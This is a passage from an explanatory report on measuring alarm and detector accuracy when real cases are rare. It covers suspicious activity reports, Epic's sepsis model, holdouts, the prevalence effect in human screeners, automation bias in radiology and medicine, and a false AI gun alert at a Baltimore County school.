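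Switzerland's figures are the most informative because they include the age of the reports. The *Annual Report 2025* from MROS, the office that receives the reports, shows that four unusual cases used 3,500 of the 4,414 reports from 2025. The other 1,371 cases used 2,961 reports, 69% of them from earlier years, mostly 2024. A few dated from before 2021. An evaluator who counted the unused reports at the end of each year would therefore have dismissed many that soon became part of a case.

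An unused report may still have value as intelligence, and reports can also be useful in bulk. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Health Care Fraud Analysis* (2026) describes how FinCEN studied 5,702 reports to find patterns in suspected health care fraud. The reports covered about $17.5 billion in suspicious activity, but that total includes lawful transactions and filing errors, so it isn't an estimate of fraud. The patterns may help banks even if nobody confirms most of the individual reports.

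But "it may be useful one day" can justify keeping any report. The authorities could test the claim by choosing 1,000 suspicious activity reports at random and recording who opened them, and why, over the next five years. If a tenth proved useful, they would know the share to within about two percentage points. Tracking this sample would be much cheaper than tracking millions of reports, though it wouldn't show how many of the suspicions were correct.

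### When treatment makes a correct alarm look wrong

Suppose a hospital's software flags 100 patients, and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 40. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the software appears to have been right about 20% of the patients it flagged, when it was right about 40%.

If *p* is the true precision and *s* is the share of real cases that the response prevents, then

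apparent precision = p × (1 − s)

Effective treatment makes the alarm look less accurate, and a perfect treatment would make every correct flag look false. It also lowers the measured recall. If another 10 patients deteriorate without a flag, the true recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, but the hospital will calculate 20 out of 30, or 67%, because treatment prevented the other 20 correctly flagged patients from deteriorating.

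The error can carry over into the next version of the software. Suppose a second group of patients never sets off the alarm, and 25% of them deteriorate. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a higher risk for this group than for the first, in which only 20% deteriorated. If the hospital then moves its alarms to the second group, patients in the first will lose the treatment that kept their rate low.

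A response can also make flags look more accurate than they are. A flagged patient may get more blood tests, and doctors who test more will diagnose more disease. Unflagged patients with the same disease may recover without ever being diagnosed.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, an American company whose software stores many hospitals' patient records, also supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

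Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis, for a precision of 12% and a recall of 33%. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

Successful treatment can't explain such poor recall. The model failed to flag 1,709 stays with sepsis. If its true recall were 80%, about 6,836 of its 6,971 flags would have been correct. Treatment would then have to have prevented sepsis in nearly 6,000 of the 6,128 flagged stays where sepsis didn't develop, which isn't credible. Treatment could explain a little of the low precision.

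Doctors' actions can also make the model look better than it is. Its inputs include signs of what doctors are already doing, so the score can rise because a doctor suspects sepsis. An alarm that goes off after the doctor has begun to act may be correct, but it adds little. Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospitals. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the entire stay, but 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as guessing.

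Both studies tested the first version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a second version that defines sepsis differently, and advised hospitals to train it on data from their own patients. The 2021 figures therefore show the risk of adopting a model without testing it locally, but they don't measure the performance of what hospitals use now.

### Withholding the response from a few flags

An organisation can estimate how often its flags are correct by not acting on a small, randomly chosen share of them. This is called a *holdout*. Payment companies need one because a blocked payment never goes through, so no cardholder can dispute it. Stripe, an online payments company, has described letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked.

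Suppose the bank in the running example blocks all its flagged payments except a random 5%. It lets through about 545, and after the waiting window it learns that about 45 were fraud. It can then estimate the detector's precision at 8.3%, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the average fraud is $100, the holdout costs about $4,500. About 500 genuine customers can make their purchases, and the bank gets correct labels for training its next detector.

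The bank can reduce the cost by letting through a larger share of the low-scoring flagged payments than of the high-scoring ones. It then has to weight the results, as in a random audit, and every flagged payment must have some chance of going through.

It would be wrong for a hospital to withhold sepsis treatment that doctors know works, however much it might learn, because it can't undo a death the way a bank can refund a defrauded customer. But before switching on an alarm, the hospital can run the software silently for a few months and compare its flags with what happens under normal care.

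If nobody knows whether the alerts help, the hospital can randomise which patients they are shown for. Suppose 200 patients are flagged for high scores. Doctors see alerts for a random half and treat the other 100 as they normally would. If 40 of those 100 deteriorate, compared with 20 in the alert group, then the flag is right 40% of the time under normal care, and the alerts prevent deterioration in about 20 of every 100 flagged patients, give or take 12.

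*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) describes a trial like this of Epic's model in a Cleveland emergency department. The researchers randomised 598 patients whom the model had flagged as at risk, and staff saw the alerts for 285 of them. Those patients typically got antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. A model with unimpressive accuracy may therefore still help patients, at least in a hospital where pharmacists also act on the alerts.

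Researchers can also randomise an extra response that hospitals don't normally offer. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial of women with a normal mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to an MRI scan or no scan. The women without a scan get the care they would have had outside the trial, and their later cancers will show how often a high score correctly predicted cancer. The main comparison, of advanced cancers, requires 27 months of follow-up.

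Staff shortages can make a holdout easier to justify. If a hospital has only 50 extra MRI appointments for 100 women with similar scores, half will go without a scan however the hospital chooses. Choosing by lottery is at least as fair as giving the scans to whoever books first, and it lets the hospital compare the two groups later.

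## How rarity affects the people who check

Audits, holdouts and investigations all depend on people recognising real cases. The calculations so far used fixed error rates for these people, for example by assuming that they confirm 90% of real flags. In practice, error rates depend on how often real cases come up. People who seldom see a real case say "no" more readily, so they miss a larger share of the real cases that do come up. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

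In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this effect with a task similar to baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects.

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---:|
| **50%** | 7% |
| **10%** | 16% |
| **1%** | 30% |

The volunteers almost never reported a tool that wasn't there. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with X-ray images of baggage, and the miss rate was 20% when half the bags contained a target and 46% when 2% did.

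When targets are rare, people seem to want stronger evidence before they say "yes" and to stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking experiments, reports that people look at fewer objects, answer "no" faster and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare.

This reluctance is often sensible. If real cases are rare, most ambiguous cases are innocent, so a reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should say "no" more often. The reluctance becomes a problem when a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm.

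People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players caught 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who are good at spotting common kinds of fraud may therefore still miss a rare one.

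### Radiologists at work

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in airport staff, and *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* found that 116 trainees were as susceptible to it as novices.

The best test with experienced professionals took place in an American hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, so half the cases they read there had cancer.

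The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in an experiment and that a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for more tests, which alone could make them readier to say "yes". Evans and colleagues couldn't avoid this difference between the two settings, because radiologists in a real clinic would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

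The main challenge to the effect in experts comes from laboratory studies that found no change in AUROC, which measures how well someone ranks real cases above ordinary ones. *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed one such study, with 14 readers. In another, *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of which were abnormal. The researchers had told most of the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal X-rays, but these expectations had no significant effect on AUROC.

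These results don't rule out that experts miss more cases when real cases are rare. AUROC doesn't depend on a reader's threshold for saying "yes", so a radiologist can rank mammograms equally well and still miss more cancers after raising that threshold. Evans and colleagues note that a reanalysis by Gur's group found changes in confidence consistent with such a shift. The chest X-ray study also didn't test conditions where cases were truly rare, since the lowest expected prevalence was 30%.

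A higher line may not explain the whole difference between the clinic and the laboratory, however. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell real cases from ordinary ones as

d′ = z(share of real cases caught) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The laboratory figures give a d′ of 1.79. If the radiologists had kept that ability in the clinic and only become more reluctant, a fall in false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%. The clinic's 30% may also reflect less thorough searching, or chance, because each figure for the clinic rests on only 50 readings.

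### Feedback and the opposite effect

Reviewers can adjust to rarity only if they know about it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, to pick out blasts in images of white blood cells. Blasts are abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The researchers reduced the share of blasts from 50% to 20% without warning.

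When participants learned after each image whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast", the professionals less so than the novices. Without feedback, neither group changed noticeably. Participants who had the feedback session first stayed reluctant in the next session, when half the cells were blasts again but nobody had told them so.

Fraud investigators could have the same problem. If fraud suddenly becomes more common but cardholders' disputes take months to arrive, investigators may keep judging cases as if fraud were still rare.

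Rarity can also make people more likely to say "yes". Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people without feedback began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. *Hip fracture or not?* found that when fractures were rare, specialists reported fewer of them, but doctors from other fields, such as dentists and neurologists, reported more. An organisation therefore can't assume that untrained reviewers with no feedback will err towards "no".

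### Why seven people can do worse than one

Organisations often ask several people to judge the same case and take the majority answer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the prevalence effect worse.

Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous (blasts) or not. The original researchers told the students what share of each block of images was cancerous but gave no feedback after the practice rounds. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues then drew seven students' answers at random for each image, took the majority, and repeated this 100 times. The majority missed more cancerous cells than the average student, and its miss rate rose as the number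 of votes increased from one to seven.

Suppose each person has a chance *p* of recognising a cancerous cell, and they judge independently. A majority of three recognises it if all three do, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is worse than one person when

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) < p

Moving everything to the right-hand side gives p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) > 0, which is true whenever p is between zero and one half. The students' average was 48.9%, just below one half.

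| Chance that one person recognises the cell | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---:|---:|
| **30%** | 22% | 13% |
| **48.9%** | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| **70%** | 78% | 87% |

Voting amplifies whatever most people already think. Some cells are harder to judge than others, so a vote can improve the results on obvious cells while making it less likely that anyone acts on the subtle ones. In the students' experiment, voting reduced misses when 25% of the cells were cancerous and increased them only when 10% were.

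An organisation could instead act on a case if any one of three reviewers says "yes". If the reviewers work independently and each recognises 48.9% of real cases, together they would catch 87%. But if each also wrongly confirms 5% of ordinary cases, together they would wrongly confirm 14%.

### An experiment on a labelling platform

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. A third of the images were *feedback items*, which already had a known correct answer. Participants saw that answer after labelling each feedback item, and their scores depended on these items. The other two-thirds were the images to be labelled, and the share of them showing cancerous cells stayed at 20% throughout the experiment.

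The researchers varied the share of feedback items that were cancerous (20% or 50%) and how the 290 participants answered (yes or no, or with a probability). Participants whose feedback items were 50% cancerous saw a set of images that was 30% cancerous overall, instead of 20%.

The researchers also *recalibrated* the probabilities, which means correcting them for consistent over- or underestimation. If p is the original answer and f the corrected one, then

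ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The values of α and β come from the feedback items, whose correct answers are known. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, the correction triples the odds, so an answer of 30% becomes 56%. The researchers corrected each person's answers separately, averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image, and then corrected the averages.

These are the results with feedback items at 20%, counting a probability above 50% as a "yes":

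| Who labelled the image | Cancerous cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| **One person, yes/no or probability** | 35% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| **One person, probability corrected** | about 58% | about 3% |
| **Nine people, yes/no** | 28% | under 3% |
| **Nine people, average probability** | well under 28% | under 3% |
| **Nine people, each corrected** | about 55% | under 3% |
| **Nine people, each corrected, then the average corrected** | about 9% | about 3% |

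Correcting each person's answers increased the number of misses. When only a fifth of cells are cancerous, a person who is unsure about a cell should usually put its chance of being cancerous below 50%, so an accurate correction turns many hesitant "yes" answers into "no". But nine hesitant people together have much more evidence than one. About 75% of the images whose corrected answers averaged roughly 36% were cancerous. The second correction raised those averages above 50%.

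In 1,000 images, 200 of them cancerous, nine yes/no votes would miss about 56 cancerous cells, while the fully corrected averages would miss about 18. The corrected averages would raise about 24 false alarms in total, so they would find about 38 more cancerous cells with at most 24 extra false alarms. That is a good tradeoff, but fitting the correction requires enough images with known answers.

With feedback items at 50%, misses fell and false alarms rose for every kind of answer, both for individuals and for groups of nine, which brought the two error rates much closer together. A platform can therefore change how its workers judge the unlabelled images without changing those images.

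The researchers also trained image-recognition models on the nine-person labels and tested them against the truth. Models trained on the yes/no labels from the 20% group missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the 28% that the labels missed. Models trained on probabilities missed significantly fewer, and models trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest. With feedback items at 50%, the models missed fewer cancerous cells and raised slightly more false alarms, just as the people had. The models' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels they learned from, so a developer would have to correct those too.

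The experiment covered one task and only two levels of feedback, and 20% is far from rare by the standards of fraud or cancer screening. The remedies still need testing on work where real cases make up 1% or less of the total.

### What this could do to the running example

In the running example, 900 of the 10,890 flags (8.3%) are real. That is close to the 10% prevalence at which the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. If the reviewers missed the same share, they would confirm 440 of the 900 real flags, and the whole system's recall would fall from 90% to 44%.

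This example illustrates how much human misses can matter, but it is not a forecast. The students were beginners who judged single images, whereas an investigator can phone a cardholder or ask for bank records. The students' 51.1% also partly reflects the difficulty of the task, since they missed some cancerous cells even when half the images were cancerous. Reviewers who know that a detector flagged a case may also lean towards confirming it, a tendency called automation bias.

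Other experiments would give quite different results:

| Miss rate taken from | Missed | Real flags confirmed | Recall of the whole system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Students and blood cells, 10% real** | 51.1% | 440 | 44% |
| **Radiologists in the clinic, about 1% real** | 30% | 630 | 63% |
| **Volunteers looking for tools, 10% real** | 16% | 756 | 76% |

The detector may reduce the effect, because staff who read only flagged cases see real ones far more often than staff who read everything.

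The effect is likely to be much stronger in a random audit of unflagged cases, where real cases are far rarer. If reviewers overlooked half of the five or so cases the detector missed in a sample of 50,000, the organisation would estimate about 50 missed cases in total instead of 100, and would overstate the detector's recall as 95% instead of 90%.

Rarity also affects the Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts a detector's precision for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose an organisation tests its reviewers on a set where half the cases are real, and they confirm 88% of the real ones. At work, where real cases are rarer, they confirm only 70% of them, along with 5% of the false flags. If the organisation uses the 88% figure in the correction, it will get a precision of 6.5% instead of 8.3%. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases, one with the natural share of real cases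 to measure reviewers' performance and another with a higher share for feedback.

### Is it just fatigue?

A reviewer who has read 150 ordinary cases in a row might miss the next real one because they are tired, not because real cases are rare. The idea that people get worse at watching for something over time, called the *vigilance decrement*, goes back to research on radar operators in the Second World War. In one series of experiments, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to notice when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. Their performance dropped after half an hour.

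Screening differs from watching for the clock hand's jump, which was over in a moment, because a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist has finished with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) discusses screening as a visual search problem.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for a vigilance decrement among 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Cancer was equally rare early and late in a session, so a drop in the share of cancers found would have suggested fatigue. They found no significant drop over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most experts over two hours.

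The experts did change in other ways. At the start of a session they wanted to call back 4.7% of women for more tests, and by the 200th case that had fallen to 3.2%. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Easier cases at the end can't explain the drop in callbacks, because in part of the study two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both wanted to call back fewer women as they went on.

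In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists' detection of cancer did fall slightly over the first 100 cases, by 0.2 per 1,000 women (about 5%), while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think both studies are consistent with readers gradually demanding more evidence, which rarity also seems to cause. The English readers could demand more evidence without missing more cancers, perhaps because they started out calling back many women with only minimal signs.

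Compulsory breaks are therefore unlikely to eliminate the prevalence effect in this kind of work. In England, false alarms rose again after each break. But the experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, so the result may not apply to a guard watching live video.

### What the remedies cost

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed or have increased false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the work with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback, but this also raised false alarms.

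A simpler remedy is to let people change their answers. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses are hasty responses that people can catch themselves. Allowing corrections probably adds few false alarms, but in later experiments it reduced the effect of rarity on misses without eliminating it.

Organisations can also plant cases to make targets more common, though this isn't guaranteed to help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners did not catch more targets with planted cases than when two people screened each image.

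Making reviewers readier to say "yes" produces more false alarms when they see more ordinary cases. Suppose a remedy moved the reviewers in the running example from the radiologists' error rates in the clinic to those in the laboratory. Misses would fall from 30% to 12%, and false alarms would rise from 20% to 27%. The reviewers would confirm 162 more of the 900 real flags and about 700 more of the 9,990 false ones, or roughly four false alarms for each extra real case. If a second person spent half an hour checking each extra confirmation, that would take about 2.7 hours per extra real case, less than half the time the organisation already spends to find one.

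If the staff had no detector and read all million cases themselves, the same remedy would help them find 180 more real cases but add about 70,000 false alarms, nearly 390 for each additional real case.

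## How the machine's verdict shapes the human one

In most of the experiments on rarity, the volunteers had no help from software, but an investigator who opens a flagged case already knows what the detector concluded. That knowledge can change the investigator's answer, and when it does, the human verdict is no longer an independent check on the detector.

Even a little copying matters when most flags are false. Suppose reviewers go along with the flag in a share *w* of cases and judge the rest for themselves. If they would wrongly confirm a share *e* of the false flags on their own judgement, the share they actually confirm is

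w + (1 − w)e

In the running example, reviewers using their own judgement confirm 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones. Suppose they simply go along with the flag one time in five. They then confirm 92% of the real flags and 24% of the false ones, which adds 18 real cases and about 1,900 false ones. Nearly 30% of the flags now look correct, although the true figure is 8.3%. If the organisation measured its reviewers' error rates on cases without a visible flag, the Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 29%.

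### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's verdict against the evidence in front of them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. *Alarm fatigue* leads to the opposite mistake. After many false alarms, people start to dismiss alarms, including correct ones, without much thought.

Automation bias is more likely when the machine is usually right and its answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its outputs get harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

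Alarm fatigue is more likely when alarms are frequent, mostly false and easy to dismiss. A reviewer in the running example has about an 18% chance of working through 20 flags without finding a real case. If real cases become ten times rarer, so that precision falls to 0.9%, the chance rises to 84%. Ignoring such flags can be sensible. At a precision of 8.3%, checking a flag is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed case is more than 12 times the burden of a check. At 0.9%, the harm must be more than 112 times the burden.

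The same detector can cause both problems. Most of its flags are wrong, so staff may stop taking them seriously. But staff have little reason to doubt it when it doesn't flag a case, because 99.99% of unflagged cases are ordinary and the rest are the 100 cases it missed.

A Texas legislative committee that investigated the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde concluded that lockdown alerts had become so frequent that some staff may not have realised the threat was imminent, a possible sign of alarm fatigue (Education Week, 2022). This is an inference from a single event, and experiments have measured automation bias much more directly.

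### Mammograms with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

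| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that looked only at its readers' everyday accuracy with a good tool therefore could not tell which readers could catch the tool's mistakes. Dratsch had expected less experienced readers to be swayed, but told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that the effect on highly experienced readers was surprising.

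The table compares accuracy under correct and wrong advice, without a no-advice baseline, so part of each gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time is also a poor one, and with it the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy works out at about 62%. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time and they reacted the same way, their accuracy would be about 77%. But they might trust a better tool more and catch an even smaller share of its errors.

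### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments also show that wrong advice can do harm, but their results differ on whom it affects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Thirty readings are too few to show that experts are immune, and wrong advice clearly affected the experts in Dratsch's study.

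*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had just completed 20 hours of training in the use and limits of AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately added errors to the suggestions for three cases. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to look at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who looked may have been larger.

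*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a weaker effect in the review of debt claims where the court may rule against someone who never responded. When the AI made a mistake, reviewers with its help were slightly more likely to make the same mistake than unassisted reviewers were. But the help made reviewers more accurate overall, with a gain of about ten percentage points on the hardest requirement, the date of the last payment. That improvement may justify a small amount of over-reliance.

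Judges often don't follow AI advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies in which people frequently overrode AI recommendations, and a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a randomised field trial, found that risk scores did not improve the accuracy of a judge's decisions to impose cash bail. The trial didn't deliberately give the judge wrong scores, so it doesn't show whether the judge would have resisted bad advice.

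Whether people can tell good advice from bad matters more than how often they follow it. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. They followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory.

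A 45% rejection rate does not by itself show that human oversight is working. If reviewers in the running example accepted 55% of flags regardless of whether the flags were correct, they would confirm 495 real cases and about 5,495 false ones. Precision would still be 8.3%, and the organisation would have lost 405 real cases and paid for the reviewers' time.

### When the second reader knows that the first was a machine

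People may also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reader had marked anything suspicious. The researchers randomised whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the reviewing radiologist knew which. The study's listed affiliations include Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

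The results for both kinds of first reader together, counting each breast separately, were:

| First reader's verdict | Total | Second reader kept it | Second reader changed it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Found a cancer** | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| **Missed a cancer** | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| **False alarm** | 394 | 201 | 193 |
| **Correct all-clear** | 998 | 943 | 55 |

The second readers corrected 213 of the 446 errors and introduced 68 new ones, which raised accuracy from about 75% to 83%. But they left half of the false alarms and most of the missed cancers uncorrected.

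When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct the error were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI rather than a human. Scepticism may not be the only reason, because the extra corrections were mainly of the AI's false alarms, some of which were probably easy to spot. For example, radiologists corrected 63% of the AI's marks on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Scrutiny also had a downside, because the AI had apparently found all 13 of the cancers that second readers dismissed.

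The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower when the first reader was an AI (80.8%) than when it was a human (85.0%). More than a third of the women had cancer, so the study can't show how the radiologists would behave in ordinary screening, where they would see far more false alarms for each cancer.

### Testing the remedies

In the German screening programme, radiologists read the images before any alert appears. This records their independent judgement, so the programme can count how often an alert changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often it did the reverse. Reading first doesn't stop radiologists from deferring to the AI afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their first reading after seeing the AI's. Some had overlooked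 something, but others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

Judging a case before learning the machine's verdict is harder when staff see only flagged cases, because they know that every case in the queue was flagged. The organisation has to mix in unflagged cases to hide the verdict. In the running example, adding one unflagged case for each flag would double the work to 10,890 hours. It would also halve the share of real cases in the queue to about 4%, which could make reviewers miss more of them. A less time-consuming option is to mix a random 500 flagged cases with a random 500 unflagged ones. That takes 500 hours and shows how much the flag affects the staff's verdicts.

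Software can withhold its low-confidence predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw every AI prediction with clinicians who saw only the more reliable ones. Withholding the others reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, perhaps because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. In cancer screening, where a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, withholding predictions could do more harm than good.

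Warning people that the machine is unreliable doesn't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after such a warning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. An explanation written by the system that made the mistake may make the mistake more persuasive. Evidence that the reviewer can test, such as a program that triggers a software flaw, ought to be more useful.

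More specific warnings worked better in a trial with 72 physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light is also a machine's verdict, so if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a physician will see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

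If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 20% of false flags and judge independently, both will confirm about 400 of the 9,990 false flags in the running example. If the flag misleads them both in the same cases, both will confirm about 2,000, and the second reviewer will add cost without correcting any of the first's errors. Sossavi and colleagues found that telling second readers who the first reader was increased the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Telling them costs nothing, but the check would be more independent if second reviewers gave their own verdict before seeing the first.

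### A school gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, software that searches school camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student was holding a bag of crisps. Officials cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police still arrived with guns drawn and detained the student and three friends.

The school district had put people between the software and the police. Staff at Omnilert, the company that makes the software, looked at the image and forwarded it, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The district's safety office then had to validate or cancel the alert, and was supposed to call the police only if it validated it. Principals and other staff received the same messages for information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* gives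 this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **7:04 pm** | The system sends the alert for review |
| **7:05 to 7:06 pm** | Two district safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| **7:17 pm** | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| **7:23 pm** | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

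Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the alert, and The Baltimore Banner quotes its findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. According to the report, zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. Investigators also couldn't verify that staff had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance records.

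The three officials who cancelled the alert made the right decision quickly, but it had no effect on the police response because the principal didn't know about it. Fifteen people had received the alert. If each had a 98% chance of noticing a cancellation, at least one of the 15 would miss it about one time in four, compared with about one time in 17 if there were three recipients. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get the alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app so that they all see the alerts in the same format. The district retrained its administrators and police partners. Training helps, but it would be safer still if the police dispatcher had to check an alert's status before sending anyone. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also cites the report's finding that the district loses control over the notifications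 once police are involved.

Omnilert said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun, while the inspector general said the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software considers objects and not a person's race. The family of the student, who is Black, disputes this finding. The inspector general's reasoning is weak because software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors for one group than another. Only a comparison of error rates would show whether this software does.

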